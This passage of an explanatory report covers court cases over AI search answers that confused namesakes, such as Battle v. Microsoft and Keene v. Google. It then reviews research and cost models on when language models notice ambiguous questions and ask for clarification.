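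The injunction carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges rejected two requests. One concerned an alleged partnership with a debt collector, which the publishers hadn't shown to be false. The other concerned selling subscriptions dubiously, and the judges wrote that neither overview contained such a statement. This is puzzling because the first overview ends by describing a known scam that sells subscriptions this way.

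The ruling is not final. It came from interim proceedings, where the judges relied on a sworn statement that the companies were unconnected, and Google offered no substantial argument against it. Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, the company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not the way AI Overviews work in general.

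### Other German rulings

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court described the same product almost the opposite way. A perfume company had objected to answers in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode that listed cheap imitations of its scents. The court rejected its request, holding that Google does not steer the content of these texts and only creates the technical conditions for presenting what other sites have published (LG Berlin II, 2026).

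The two results are easier to reconcile than the two descriptions. The Berlin case was about trade marks, and a company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication. The overviews' source websites also compared the perfumes, so the system hadn't invented a connection between unrelated companies. A lawyer defending a conflated answer could still quote the Berlin judges on who controls the text.

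Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues that German courts are converging on liability for what these systems generate. He lists rulings based on competition law or personality rights from Frankfurt and Hamburg in September 2025 and from Hamm in May 2026. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question nationally. The Berlin decision, which he doesn't mention, makes the convergence look less complete.

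### Battle v. Microsoft

An American case raised the question of namesakes more directly but went to arbitration. Jeffery Battle, who lives in Maryland, sued Microsoft in July 2023 without a lawyer. He alleged that its Bing search engine and Copilot chatbot conflated him with a convicted terrorist with a similar name. His claims included defamation, negligence and product liability.

The United States District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) sent the dispute to arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold, without deciding whether Microsoft's products had confused the two men or whether such a confusion would be defamatory. Battle had held a Microsoft account since 2003, and Microsoft's terms require users in the United States to take disputes about Bing and Copilot to private arbitration. Microsoft's records showed that he had clicked to accept the latest version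 of the terms on 12 October 2023, three months after he filed the suit.

The outcome depended on Battle being a Microsoft customer. A conflated answer can harm someone who has never used the product that generated it, and a person with no Microsoft account would not have accepted the arbitration clause.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene's lawsuit against Google involves a different kind of mix-up, if his allegations are true. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the Apple TV series "Black Bird" dramatises his story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a blog report on the complaint he filed on 14 October, lists the statements he attributes to Google.

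According to the complaint, Google stated in May 2025, citing Wikipedia, that Keene was serving a life sentence without parole, and later stated that the sentence was for murdering three women. Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claims. He also alleges that Google stated in an AI Overview in June 2026 that he was in prison in Butner, North Carolina.

The life sentence and the prison match Larry Hall, a convicted kidnapper and suspected serial killer. In the story behind "Black Bird", the FBI sends Keene into a prison to befriend Hall and get a confession. Although the two men have different names, most pages about one also discuss the other because they are part of the same story, so a model that summarises such a page can attach Hall's sentence to Keene. This explanation is inferred from the matching details, and no court has confirmed it.

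If it is right, the usual remedies for namesakes would not help. Asking "Which James Keene do you mean?" would be pointless, and sorting the search results by person would fail because the same page belongs under both men. The system would have to work out which man each sentence is about.

Other statements in the complaint look more like disputes about Keene's own past than confusion with a second person. He objects to overviews that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin.

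In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of the case to proceed. Google had argued that AI Overviews are not statements of fact, and pointed to a notice that AI may make mistakes. The judge left open whether the notice had appeared. Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. He therefore stresses in his complaint that he first contacted Google in May 2025, and alleges that the company apologised privately for an unknown error by its AI while false statements continued to appear until late September 2026.

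## Models can notice an ambiguous question and still answer it

A model may answer about the wrong Michael Jordan because it failed to detect that the name was ambiguous, or because it detected the ambiguity and answered anyway. These two failures need different remedies. To distinguish them, researchers ask a model whether a question is ambiguous, and separately test how it responds to the question alone. Much of this work uses AmbigQA, a dataset built from real searches.

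### Search questions with more than one answer

In *AMBIGQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took 14,042 questions that people typed into Google. Paid annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found several, they rewrote the question once for each answer, changing as little as possible. "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" became one question about Clay Matthews Jr. (69.5 sacks) and another about his son, Clay Matthews III (91.5 sacks).

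In the two carefully checked parts of the dataset, 51% and 56% of the questions had several answers. In the remaining part, where each question had only one annotator, the figure was 47%, presumably because a person working alone misses some readings. Namesakes are a minority of the cases. In a sample of 100 items, 23 left open which entity the user meant, while 39 left open which event, such as the informal or the legal wedding of two characters in *Grey's Anatomy*.

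Many of the ambiguities became apparent only through research. Few people asked when the first Harry Potter film came out would think to distinguish the London premiere on 4 November 2001 from the cinema release twelve days later. Two annotators working independently on the same question also often found different sets of answers, and their agreement was only 60.8 F1. So a "clear" label in AmbigQA means that nobody found a second answer, but one may still exist.

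### Ten models, asked to judge and asked to answer

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 of these questions, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, along with 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous ones. They scored ten models' answers, asked the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, and had another model, GPT-5 nano, label each reply as an answer, a question or a refusal. They ran every test with and without Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The table gives percentages for the runs without passages. Balanced accuracy is calculated from their figures, and "flagged" means the model judged the question ambiguous.

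| Model | Flagged, ambiguous questions | Flagged, clear questions | Balanced accuracy | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 59.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 55.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
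| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 54.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 53.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 52.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 52.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 50.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and none asked for clarification on more than 4.9%. GPT-4o flagged four in five of the questions as ambiguous when told to judge them, but asked for clarification on only one in two hundred. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing", and suspect that training rewards direct answers.

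Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but they also made the models even less likely to ask for clarification. Claude Sonnet went from asking on 2.3% of ambiguous questions to 0.3%, and Claude Haiku from 4.9% to 2.4%. Haiku's requests did become better targeted, because they fell much further on clear questions, from 5.4% to 0.5%.

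The exact asking rates are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 nano's labels are inconsistent. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, none as refusing and 0.3% as asking something. Those figures imply that at least 99.2% only answered, but GPT-5 nano put 91.7% in that category. If every reply in the gap contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would still have asked only about 8% of the time.

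Su and Cardie also asked for a direct answer in the answering setting, so a model that asked a question back was partly disregarding the request. It's unclear which Claude models they used, because the main text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, while an appendix table lists version 4.5 of both.

### How much the models know

False alarms are the main problem with "knowing". GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions but also 62% of the clear ones, so much of its success came from flagging most questions. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a model's scores on the two groups. A model that flags everything, nothing or a random selection gets 50%. The ten models averaged 56% without passages and 60% with them. The best result was Claude Sonnet's 67% with passages.

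These numbers are easier to interpret with a simple model of guessing. Suppose a model recognises whether a question is ambiguous for a share k of the questions, and on the rest it guesses, flagging a fraction g. Then:

flagged among ambiguous questions = k + (1 − k)g

flagged among clear questions = (1 − k)g

Subtracting the second figure from the first gives k, which is about 18% for GPT-4o (80.3 − 61.9), about 24% for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, and 12% on average across all ten models.

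Those values may be too low, because some of the labels are wrong. If a fifth of the labels in each group were wrong, the measured difference would be roughly 60% of its true size, and the true figure behind GPT-4.1's 24% would be about 40%. But wrong labels can't easily explain why GPT-4.1 also flagged 52% of the rewrites, which annotators had worded to have a single reading. The instructions may have contributed, because they defined a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different entities, time periods or contexts, and a determined reader can find more than one possibility in almost any short question.

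Models notice ambiguity more often than they ask about it, but the gap is smaller than it first appears. GPT-4.1's near-zero asking rate should be compared with a recognition rate of roughly 24% to 40%, rather than 76%. Without passages, Claude Haiku, which asked most often, asked about clear questions slightly more often than ambiguous ones, so its questions weren't a sign that it had recognized ambiguity.

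A model may also know of only one answer. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ambiguity in a question from the part of it that a given model can act on. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that has learned only about the 2016 film can offer only Johansson. Tang and colleagues propose that a model should decline if it can supply no valid answer, answer if it can supply one, and ask if it can supply several.

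By that standard, some of the cases in Su and Cardie's results where a model didn't mention the ambiguity weren't failures. GPT-4.1 answered every rewrite correctly for only 21% of the ambiguous questions, so for most of them it lacked at least one answer. But the standard is too narrow for namesakes. A model can ask whether the user means the father or the son without knowing how many sacks either Clay Matthews made, and then look up the number for the right one.

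Tang and colleagues also found evidence that label quality affects scores. They asked GPT-5.5 to list all plausible answers to each question and compared its list with the reference answers it could reproduce when given the matching rewrite. The lists scored an F1 of 47 on ordinary AmbigQA questions and 68 on 100 questions whose annotations the researchers had curated by hand. The two sets contain different questions, so cleaner labels may not account for the whole difference.

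### A signal inside the model

Small models' internal vectors seem to contain more information about ambiguity than the models' stated judgements do. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained a simple classifier to tell ambiguous AmbigQA questions from their unambiguous rewrites using only a model's internal vectors. It was right 91% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, 93% for Mistral 7B and 95% for Gemma 7B. Most of the signal was in a single number of the vector for Mistral and Gemma, and in three for Llama.

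The researchers then took 500 ambiguous questions that each model had answered directly and changed only those numbers. Gemma declined or asked for clarification on 13% of the questions, Mistral on 18% and Llama on 52%. The signal can therefore influence whether a model answers, even though models normally answer despite it.

It is less certain that the signal represents ambiguity. A rewrite usually contains an extra name, year or other detail, so the classifier may have learned to detect detail instead. Zhang and colleagues tested it on trivia questions and it correctly classed 89% to 98.5% as clear, but trivia questions also tend to be long and detailed. A harder test would use AmbigQA's original clear questions, which people typed in the same brief style as the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie's models often mistakenly flagged these questions as ambiguous.

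### Newer models

Most of the models in Su and Cardie's study were already old when it appeared in May 2026. The more recent *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and also lets the conversation continue for up to ten turns. A simulated user has one reading of the question in mind and corrects the model if it assumes another. The user answers the model's questions if they concern the ambiguity, and otherwise tells it to use its best judgement. The AmbigQA part of the test has 1,142 questions with 3,649 readings, and each reading gets its own conversation.

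| Model and instructions | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Turns | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no guidance | 0.88 | 0.05 | 1.85 | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.4, no guidance | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.90 | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4, told to ask if it detects ambiguity | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.20 | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4, prompt refined on past mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.10 | 39.5% |

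A clean conversation has no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions. Without guidance, about 31% of both models' conversations were clean. A model that always answers at once commits to one reading, so it can be right in only one of the conversations about that question. Over the whole test, such a model could have at most 1,142 clean conversations out of 3,649, or 31.3%. Both models came within a percentage point of that maximum, as one would expect if they hardly ever asked which reading the user meant.

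Dutta and colleagues call one recurring mistake a "default entity trap", in which the model picks the globally dominant reading, such as the US over the UK or a film over a radio programme. If a user asks "How many goals did Ronaldo score?", they might mean Cristiano Ronaldo or the Brazilian Ronaldo Nazário, but a model in this trap would answer about whichever is the default.

When told to ask, GPT-5.4 made about two thirds fewer wrong assumptions, but it asked again about some things the user had already settled, and conversations more than doubled in length. In one pattern, the user explained what they meant by "why" and the model kept dividing that meaning into finer variants. A real user would probably have given up sooner than the simulated one. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these rates may not hold for the latest ones.

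### Names that models know but misread

A model can also misread a name when the question leaves little doubt about its meaning. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested this with 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else, such as Apple, Amazon, Boeing and Jaguar. They first confirmed that each of six models could describe both meanings, for example by asking about "fruit Apple" and "company Apple". Then they asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year or a date of birth. They scored whether the reply concerned the right kind of thing, regardless of whether the fact was correct.

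To find out which meaning each model preferred, the researchers asked it to sort the names into groups without telling it how. The models chose the right meaning 85.4% of the time when the property required the preferred meaning, and 74.5% of the time when it required the other. Naming the type explicitly, as in "company Apple", raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%. GPT-4o had the best overall score, but it chose the right meaning only 83.7% of the time when the property required the meaning it didn't prefer and the prompt didn't name the type.

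None of the models took "date of birth for Boeing" to mean William Boeing, the founder. Even when the prompt said "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing is a multinational corporation. The models did better with Disney, Tesla and Versace, where the person is more popular than the company on Wikipedia. This fits entity linkers' tendency to favor famous entities, though 49 names are too few to measure the effect precisely.

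In the same study, whether models acknowledged ambiguity depended heavily on the wording of the question. Sedova and colleagues asked them whether each name could mean anything other than the given type, and allowed only "yes" or "no". Llama 3 70B said yes for every name. But for everything except animals and fruits, the models on average confirmed no more than 53% of the names, although they had just described both meanings. Su and Cardie's models instead reported ambiguity that wasn't there when given a longer prompt that spelled out many kinds of ambiguity. A model's explicit judgement of ambiguity is therefore an unreliable measure of what it knows.

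These models also contradicted facts they had just given. When asked whether Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, GPT-3.5 said no, then added that he was actually born on that date.

### Do people ask more than models?

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. This compares humans as users with models as assistants. In logs from two chatbot services, users sought or gave clarification of the model's replies in 6% of their turns, while the models did so for users' requests in 2% of theirs. In a third set of conversations, where a person played the assistant, the human assistant also clarified in 2% of turns.

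So the models asked about as often as human assistants did, although the tasks differed. But the models seem to have needed to ask more often. Users reworded or corrected their requests in about 23% of turns with the chatbots and about 7% of turns with a human assistant.

In an earlier experiment, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) took real conversations, stopped them before each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, and had GPT-3.5 write that turn. In emotional support, people asked for clarification in 3.05% of turns and GPT-3.5 in none. In English lessons the figures were 3.77% and 0.57%, and in appeals for charity donations 0.28% and none. GPT-3.5 asked less often than people, but people didn't ask often either. These are shares of all turns, most of which probably needed no clarification, so they don't show how often people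 or GPT-3.5 ask when something is unclear.

Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, looked at the ambiguous instructions themselves and got the opposite result. They used transcripts of a building game in Minecraft, where one player sees the target structure and tells another what to build. In 16 places, the instruction contained a phrase that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end" of a row with two ends. The human builders asked about none of them. Given the same conversations, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question in five of the 16 cases, and the older Llama 2 13B asked none.

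The instructions probably explain much of this reversal. Madge and colleagues told the models that they must include a question if an instruction might be unclear, and required a reply format with a space for one. Llama 3.3 70B used that space often, asking 383 questions over the experiment. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar change in GPT-5.4 when they told it to ask. The models in these studies asked less than people in the same position when they had no such instruction, but could ask more when they had one.

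The builders in the game did ask questions, but about other things, such as what colour the blocks should be or which way a row should run. They often placed some blocks first and then asked "like that?". In one game, the builder misread "the previous one", the other player wrote "not the one you just placed", and the builder fixed it. Guessing works well there because both players can see the blocks and undo a mistake in seconds. But a user who wanted the number of the father's sacks and gets the son's sees only a plausible answer, so they may not notice the mistake.

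## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

A simple rule for deciding whether to ask which Clay Matthews a user means compares the expected costs of three replies:

cost of a silent guess = (1 − p_max) × H

cost of a stated assumption = (1 − p_max) × h

cost of a clarifying question = c + e × H

Here p_max is the probability of the most likely candidate, so 1 − p_max is the chance that the user meant someone else. H is the harm of silently answering about the wrong person, and h is the harm of the same mistake when the reply names the person the model assumed. If the model asks a question instead, c is the harm of taking up the user's time, and e is the chance that the model still picks the wrong person afterwards, perhaps because the user misread the options.

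Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user means the son, Clay Matthews III. The table uses the made-up values H = 10, h = 2, c = 1 and e = 0. In the last column, the model is about to do something irreversible, such as sending a confidential file to one of two colleagues with the same name. The harm is then 100, and naming the recipient afterwards doesn't reduce it.

| Reply | Question about football | Sending the file |
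|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Stated assumption | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Clarifying question | 1 | 1 |

For the football question, answering with a stated assumption causes the least trouble. A user who meant the father can see that the figure is for Clay Matthews III and type a short correction, and everyone else already has their answer. For the file, asking a question causes a twentieth as much trouble as either kind of guess.

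If a clarifying question always reveals which candidate the user means, asking is better than guessing silently when p_max is below 1 − c/H. That threshold is 90% for the football question and 99% for the file, so a model should sometimes ask even when one candidate is very likely. Asking is better than stating an assumption only when p_max is below 1 − c/h, which is 50% for the football question. p_max might be that low when five people share a name and are about equally likely.

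Stating the assumption keeps the cost low only if users read it. If a share s of the users who meant the father overlook the name, the cost rises to 0.2 × (2 + 8s), which exceeds the cost of asking once s is above 37.5%. If the model still picked the wrong person 5% of the time after asking, the cost of asking would be 1.5 for football and 6 for the file.

### When every candidate gives the same answer

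A shared name is not enough reason to ask which person the user means. If the user asks which sport Clay Matthews played, the answer is American football for both father and son. A wrong guess does no harm, so asking only wastes time, even if the user is equally likely to mean either man.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) includes such cases in a benchmark called Ask2Decide, where an AI agent has to make a plan but only a human operator knows some of the relevant facts. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a solver, rather than a human judge, can determine whether a question was worth asking by calculating how much worse the plan could turn out if a particular fact stays unknown. The benchmark also has "twins", which are controls for facts that leave the plan unchanged.

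A clarifying question can become worthwhile later in the conversation. If the user goes on to ask how many sacks Matthews made, the answer is different for the father and the son, so the model can then ask which one the user means.

### Where the rule comes from

Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how to value information by how much it improves a decision. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied this kind of reasoning to software assistants. His program LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

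If a wanted action gains B and an unwanted one loses L, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)L more than doing nothing. Acting is therefore better when p is above

p* = L / (L + B)

For example, if an unwanted calendar window loses 1 and a wanted appointment gains 3, the program should act when p is above 25%.

In *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, Paek and Horvitz (2000) extended the approach to spoken conversation and applied it to a prototype receptionist for Microsoft's offices. They drew on research suggesting that people weigh the trouble of asking now against the trouble of sorting out a misunderstanding later.

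Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, valued individual questions by their likely answers. They trained a model on about 77,000 posts from technical help forums, each with a clarifying question and its answer. The value of a question q about a post is

value(q) = Σ P(a | post, q) × U(post + a)

The sum runs over the possible answers a, and U measures how complete the post would be with that answer added. This formula can be used to rank questions but not to decide whether to ask one, because it doesn't subtract the burden of asking or the value of answering immediately.

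Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, estimate how good the best action would be after each possible answer, average these values, and subtract the value of the best action now. The model asks only if the difference is greater than c, the cost of asking. In the football example, if the only alternative to asking is to guess silently, acting now has a value of −2 and acting after an answer has a value of 0. The difference of 2 is greater than the cost of 1, so the model should ask.

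Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights, and shopping. The penalty for each question was the same in the animal and diagnosis tasks, but the reward for a correct diagnosis was ten times larger, which justified more questions. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and question penalty.

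The method did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the mixed animal and diagnosis task, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. With accurate estimates, the method should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much it would learn from asking. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

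The best alternative was often a confidence threshold, where the model keeps asking questions until its confidence reaches a set level. On the same task, the best threshold was 0.9 when each question carried a penalty of 0.01, and 0.5 when the penalty was 0.10. A model with one fixed threshold for every situation will therefore ask too many questions in some and too few in others.

### When the user can correct the answer

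Many systems for deciding when to ask assume that the conversation ends once the model answers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that drops this assumption. REVOIR simulates how the user would reply to a question and how they might correct an answer, then asks or answers depending on which has the higher expected net value.

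REVOIR was tested on ambiguous questions derived from AmbigQA, with another model playing the user. REVOIR asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose with every other method tested on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. On a household planning test without such corrections, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask, which satisfied 44%.

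Extra reasoning did not remove the need for such a rule. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very few clarifying questions at any reasoning effort above low.

The simulated user checks each answer against a known intention, but a real user may not notice that "91.5" is the wrong man's total. When people share a name, relying on the user to correct mistakes therefore makes sense only if the reply makes clear which person it is about.

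### Estimating how likely a guess is to be right

The rule needs a value for p_max, and a model's own confidence is an obvious place to look. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, studied selective answering, in which a model answers only if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. They compared several ways to measure confidence in Google's PaLM:

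- Likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer.
- Repetition is the share of ten sampled answers that match the model's main answer.
- Diversity is higher when the ten samples contain fewer different answers.

For ambiguous questions, the model first wrote out a specific interpretation and then answered it. The table shows the percentage of questions that a model could answer while staying at least 80% accurate on them. The last column is for Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions.

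| Confidence measure | PaLM, clear questions | PaLM, AmbigQA | Flan-PaLM, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 44.2 | 17.4 | 27.3 |
| Diversity | 44.8 | 16.1 | 28.1 |
| Repetition | 45.4 | 26.2 | 52.9 |

The three measures worked about equally well on clear questions, but repetition worked much better on AmbigQA. Asking the model to check its own answer worked badly even on clear questions, at 9.0%.

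These scores count an answer as correct if it fits any reading of the question, so giving the son's sacks would count even if the user had asked about the father. The results therefore show when an answer is likely to be true of someone the question could refer to, but deciding whether to ask also depends on how likely it is that the user meant that person.

### Doubt about the person and doubt about the facts

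Cole and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is clear. An ordinary confidence score combines them:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | meaning) × P(meaning | question)

The sum runs over the possible meanings. The table below shows what this does to a model's confidence that Clay Matthews made 91.5 sacks.

| What the model has to go on | Confidence in 91.5 | What would help |
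|---|---|---|
| It has both totals, and father and son are equally likely | 50% | Asking which man |
| The son is certain, but his total is only 50% likely to be 91.5 | 50% | Looking up his total |
| It has both totals but never considers the father | 100% | Asking, if the user might mean the father |

The first two rows have the same score but need different remedies. In the second row, asking "Do you mean the father or the son?" would annoy the user without making the answer more reliable. In the third row, the score is as high as it can be, but the answer may be about the wrong man, so a question may still be needed. The score alone is therefore not enough to decide when to ask.

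Cole and colleagues also tried to use their confidence measures to detect ambiguous questions. The best measure was right 58% of the time on a set where 53% of the questions were ambiguous, so labeling every question ambiguous would have done nearly as well.

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tried to measure doubt about the user's meaning separately. Their method, Intent-Sim, has the model write a clarifying question and then sample ten replies a user might give. Another model groups replies that mean the same thing, and the method calculates the entropy of the groups. In the paper's example, the user asks "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" and the model asks, in effect, whether they mean awards won or nominations. Of the simulated replies, 80% were for awards won and 20% were for nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

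The 80% matters more to the rule than the entropy does, and both come from the same samples. Entropy also ignores the harm from a wrong guess. If the user's likely intentions were the same, the entropy for Clay Matthews would be the same whether the user asked for his sport or his sack total, even though choosing the wrong Clay Matthews would make only the sack total wrong.

In theory, Intent-Sim avoids needless questions about names with one dominant reading, but its gains in Zhang and Choi's tests were modest. In their example, "She's from Boston" rarely refers to Boston, Georgia. They scored how well each method identified answers that clarification would improve, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Intent-Sim did best in four of six combinations of task and model. Its top score was 0.628, for GPT-3 on AmbigQA, where the entropy of ordinary sampled answers scored 0.625. For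 Llama 2 7B on the same questions, it scored 0.501.

Even so, a weak signal can spare users some clarifying questions. When Zhang and Choi let GPT-3 clarify the 30% of AmbigQA questions with the highest entropy, it gained 49% of the improvement from clarifying all of them. Choosing at random would have gained about 30%. All these models are old, and newer ones may simulate users better. But the simulated users come from the same model that answers the question. If that model strongly favours the most famous person with a given name, its simulated users probably will too, and the entropy will be too low when a real user means someone obscure.

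### "When to Ask, When to Answer"

In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (November 2026), Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested whether models can learn to ask clarifying questions only when worthwhile. They used shopping conversations in which a customer refers to an item, as in "How much does that one cost?" The model receives the conversation and a list of items the customer might mean, with details such as brand, price, customer rating and position in the shop. The list leaves out colours and patterns.

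At each turn, the model either names an item, which ends the episode, or asks about one of eleven attributes. A scripted customer always answers truthfully. A correct item earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question costs 0.1, with a limit of three questions. The average reward is

reward = (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × questions per episode

The researchers wrote a program to count how many questions each episode needs. It is given the right item and repeatedly asks about the attribute that best divides the remaining items. Of the 2,483 test episodes, 1,701 needed no question, 550 needed one and 184 needed two. The other 48 needed at least three or could not be resolved.

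All the policies use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers first trained it to imitate the program's decisions on 29,635 episodes, about 18,600 of them synthetic. Their own method, BACE, keeps this imitation model fixed. At each turn the imitation model writes one possible question and one possible answer, and a small added component called the chooser estimates the value of each and picks the better one. To help the chooser, BACE tracks which items the customer's replies have ruled out.

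The researchers first tried both asking and answering at every turn of 150 episodes and trained the chooser on the resulting rewards. They then trained it on roughly 11,000 real episodes with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its actions earn.

BACE was compared with two existing reinforcement-learning methods that start from the same imitation model. GRPO compares several attempts at the same episode and reinforces the better ones. ArCHer trains one part to estimate the value of each turn and another to write the text. The remaining policies in the table use the original model without training.

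| Policy | Accuracy | Questions per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to identify the item | 78.2% | 0.79 | 0.486 |
| Reason about the ambiguity, then decide | 85.5% | 1.91 | 0.518 |
| Never ask | 79.2% | 0 | 0.584 |
| Ask at least once, until confidence reaches 0.6 | 88.1% | 1.29 | 0.633 |
| Ask only if confidence is below 0.6 | 84.5% | 0.44 | 0.646 |
| Always ask exactly once | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0.684 |
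| ArCHer | 97.9% | 0.40 | 0.918 |
| GRPO | 98.3% | 0.39 | 0.926 |
| Imitation | 99.0% | 0.43 | 0.938 |
| BACE | 99.2% | 0.43 | 0.940 |

Without instructions, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the episodes that didn't need one, but in the ambiguous episodes it asked nothing 73.9% of the time. On a separate development set, only six of the 368 first replies that counted as questions asked which item the customer meant, while 234 were offers or follow-ups, such as asking whether the customer needed anything else.

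BACE's advantage over imitation is tiny overall. It is clearest in the 48 hardest episodes, where BACE stopped after the right number of questions and named the right item 56.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for imitation, a difference of about four episodes. GRPO did so 25.0% of the time and ArCHer 20.0%, and their most common mistake was answering when they should have asked one more question. BACE helped more when the imitation model was weaker, raising the score of one trained only on real episodes from 0.908 to 0.945.

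The reward makes the decision to ask unusually easy. A wrong answer scores 2 points less than a right one, while asking a question deducts 0.1 points. A question that settles the matter is therefore worth asking unless the best guess is at least 95% likely to be right. With two equally likely items, guessing scores 0 on average and asking scores 0.9. BACE learned to ask whenever more than one item remained, and this rule accounts for over 99% of its decisions.

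Unambiguous episodes also list only one item, so a model can see from the list that no question is needed. Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge this, and say that the episodes that need two or more questions are the ones that test whether a model knows when to stop asking. The episodes don't include the hardest case for namesakes, where one candidate is much more likely than the others and a guess may be better than a question. The model also can't state an assumption and let the customer correct it.

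### The case against asking by default

"Always ask exactly once" beat the confidence threshold in the shopping test, but this supports asking by default only when the penalty for each question is small. If the penalty were 0.2 instead of 0.1, always asking once would earn 0.584, the same as never asking.

Questions may well bother real users more than that. A question interrupts them, and answering the same kind of question all day is tedious. Dong and colleagues warn that too many questions frustrate users and erode their trust. Timing also matters, and Horvitz designed LookOut to withdraw its question if a busy user didn't respond.

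Users usually know what they meant. Cole and colleagues point out that people don't normally leave out details on purpose, and that they believe they have given enough information. A basketball fan who asks about Michael Jordan may find "Which Michael Jordan?" obtuse.

A student reading a machine-learning textbook may be as sure as a basketball fan that "Michael Jordan" is clear. Neither would think to add a detail, so the lack of one isn't evidence that the name is unambiguous.

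These objections count against asking every time, but they don't justify guessing silently. Suppose that in 90 of 100 requests the likeliest candidate has a probability of 99%, and in the other ten it has a probability of 60%. With the costs from the football example, the totals are:

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Ask every time | 100 |
| Always guess silently | 9 + 40 = 49 |
| Ask about the ten doubtful names and guess silently on the rest | 9 + 10 = 19 |
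| Always state the assumption | 1.8 + 8 = 9.8 |

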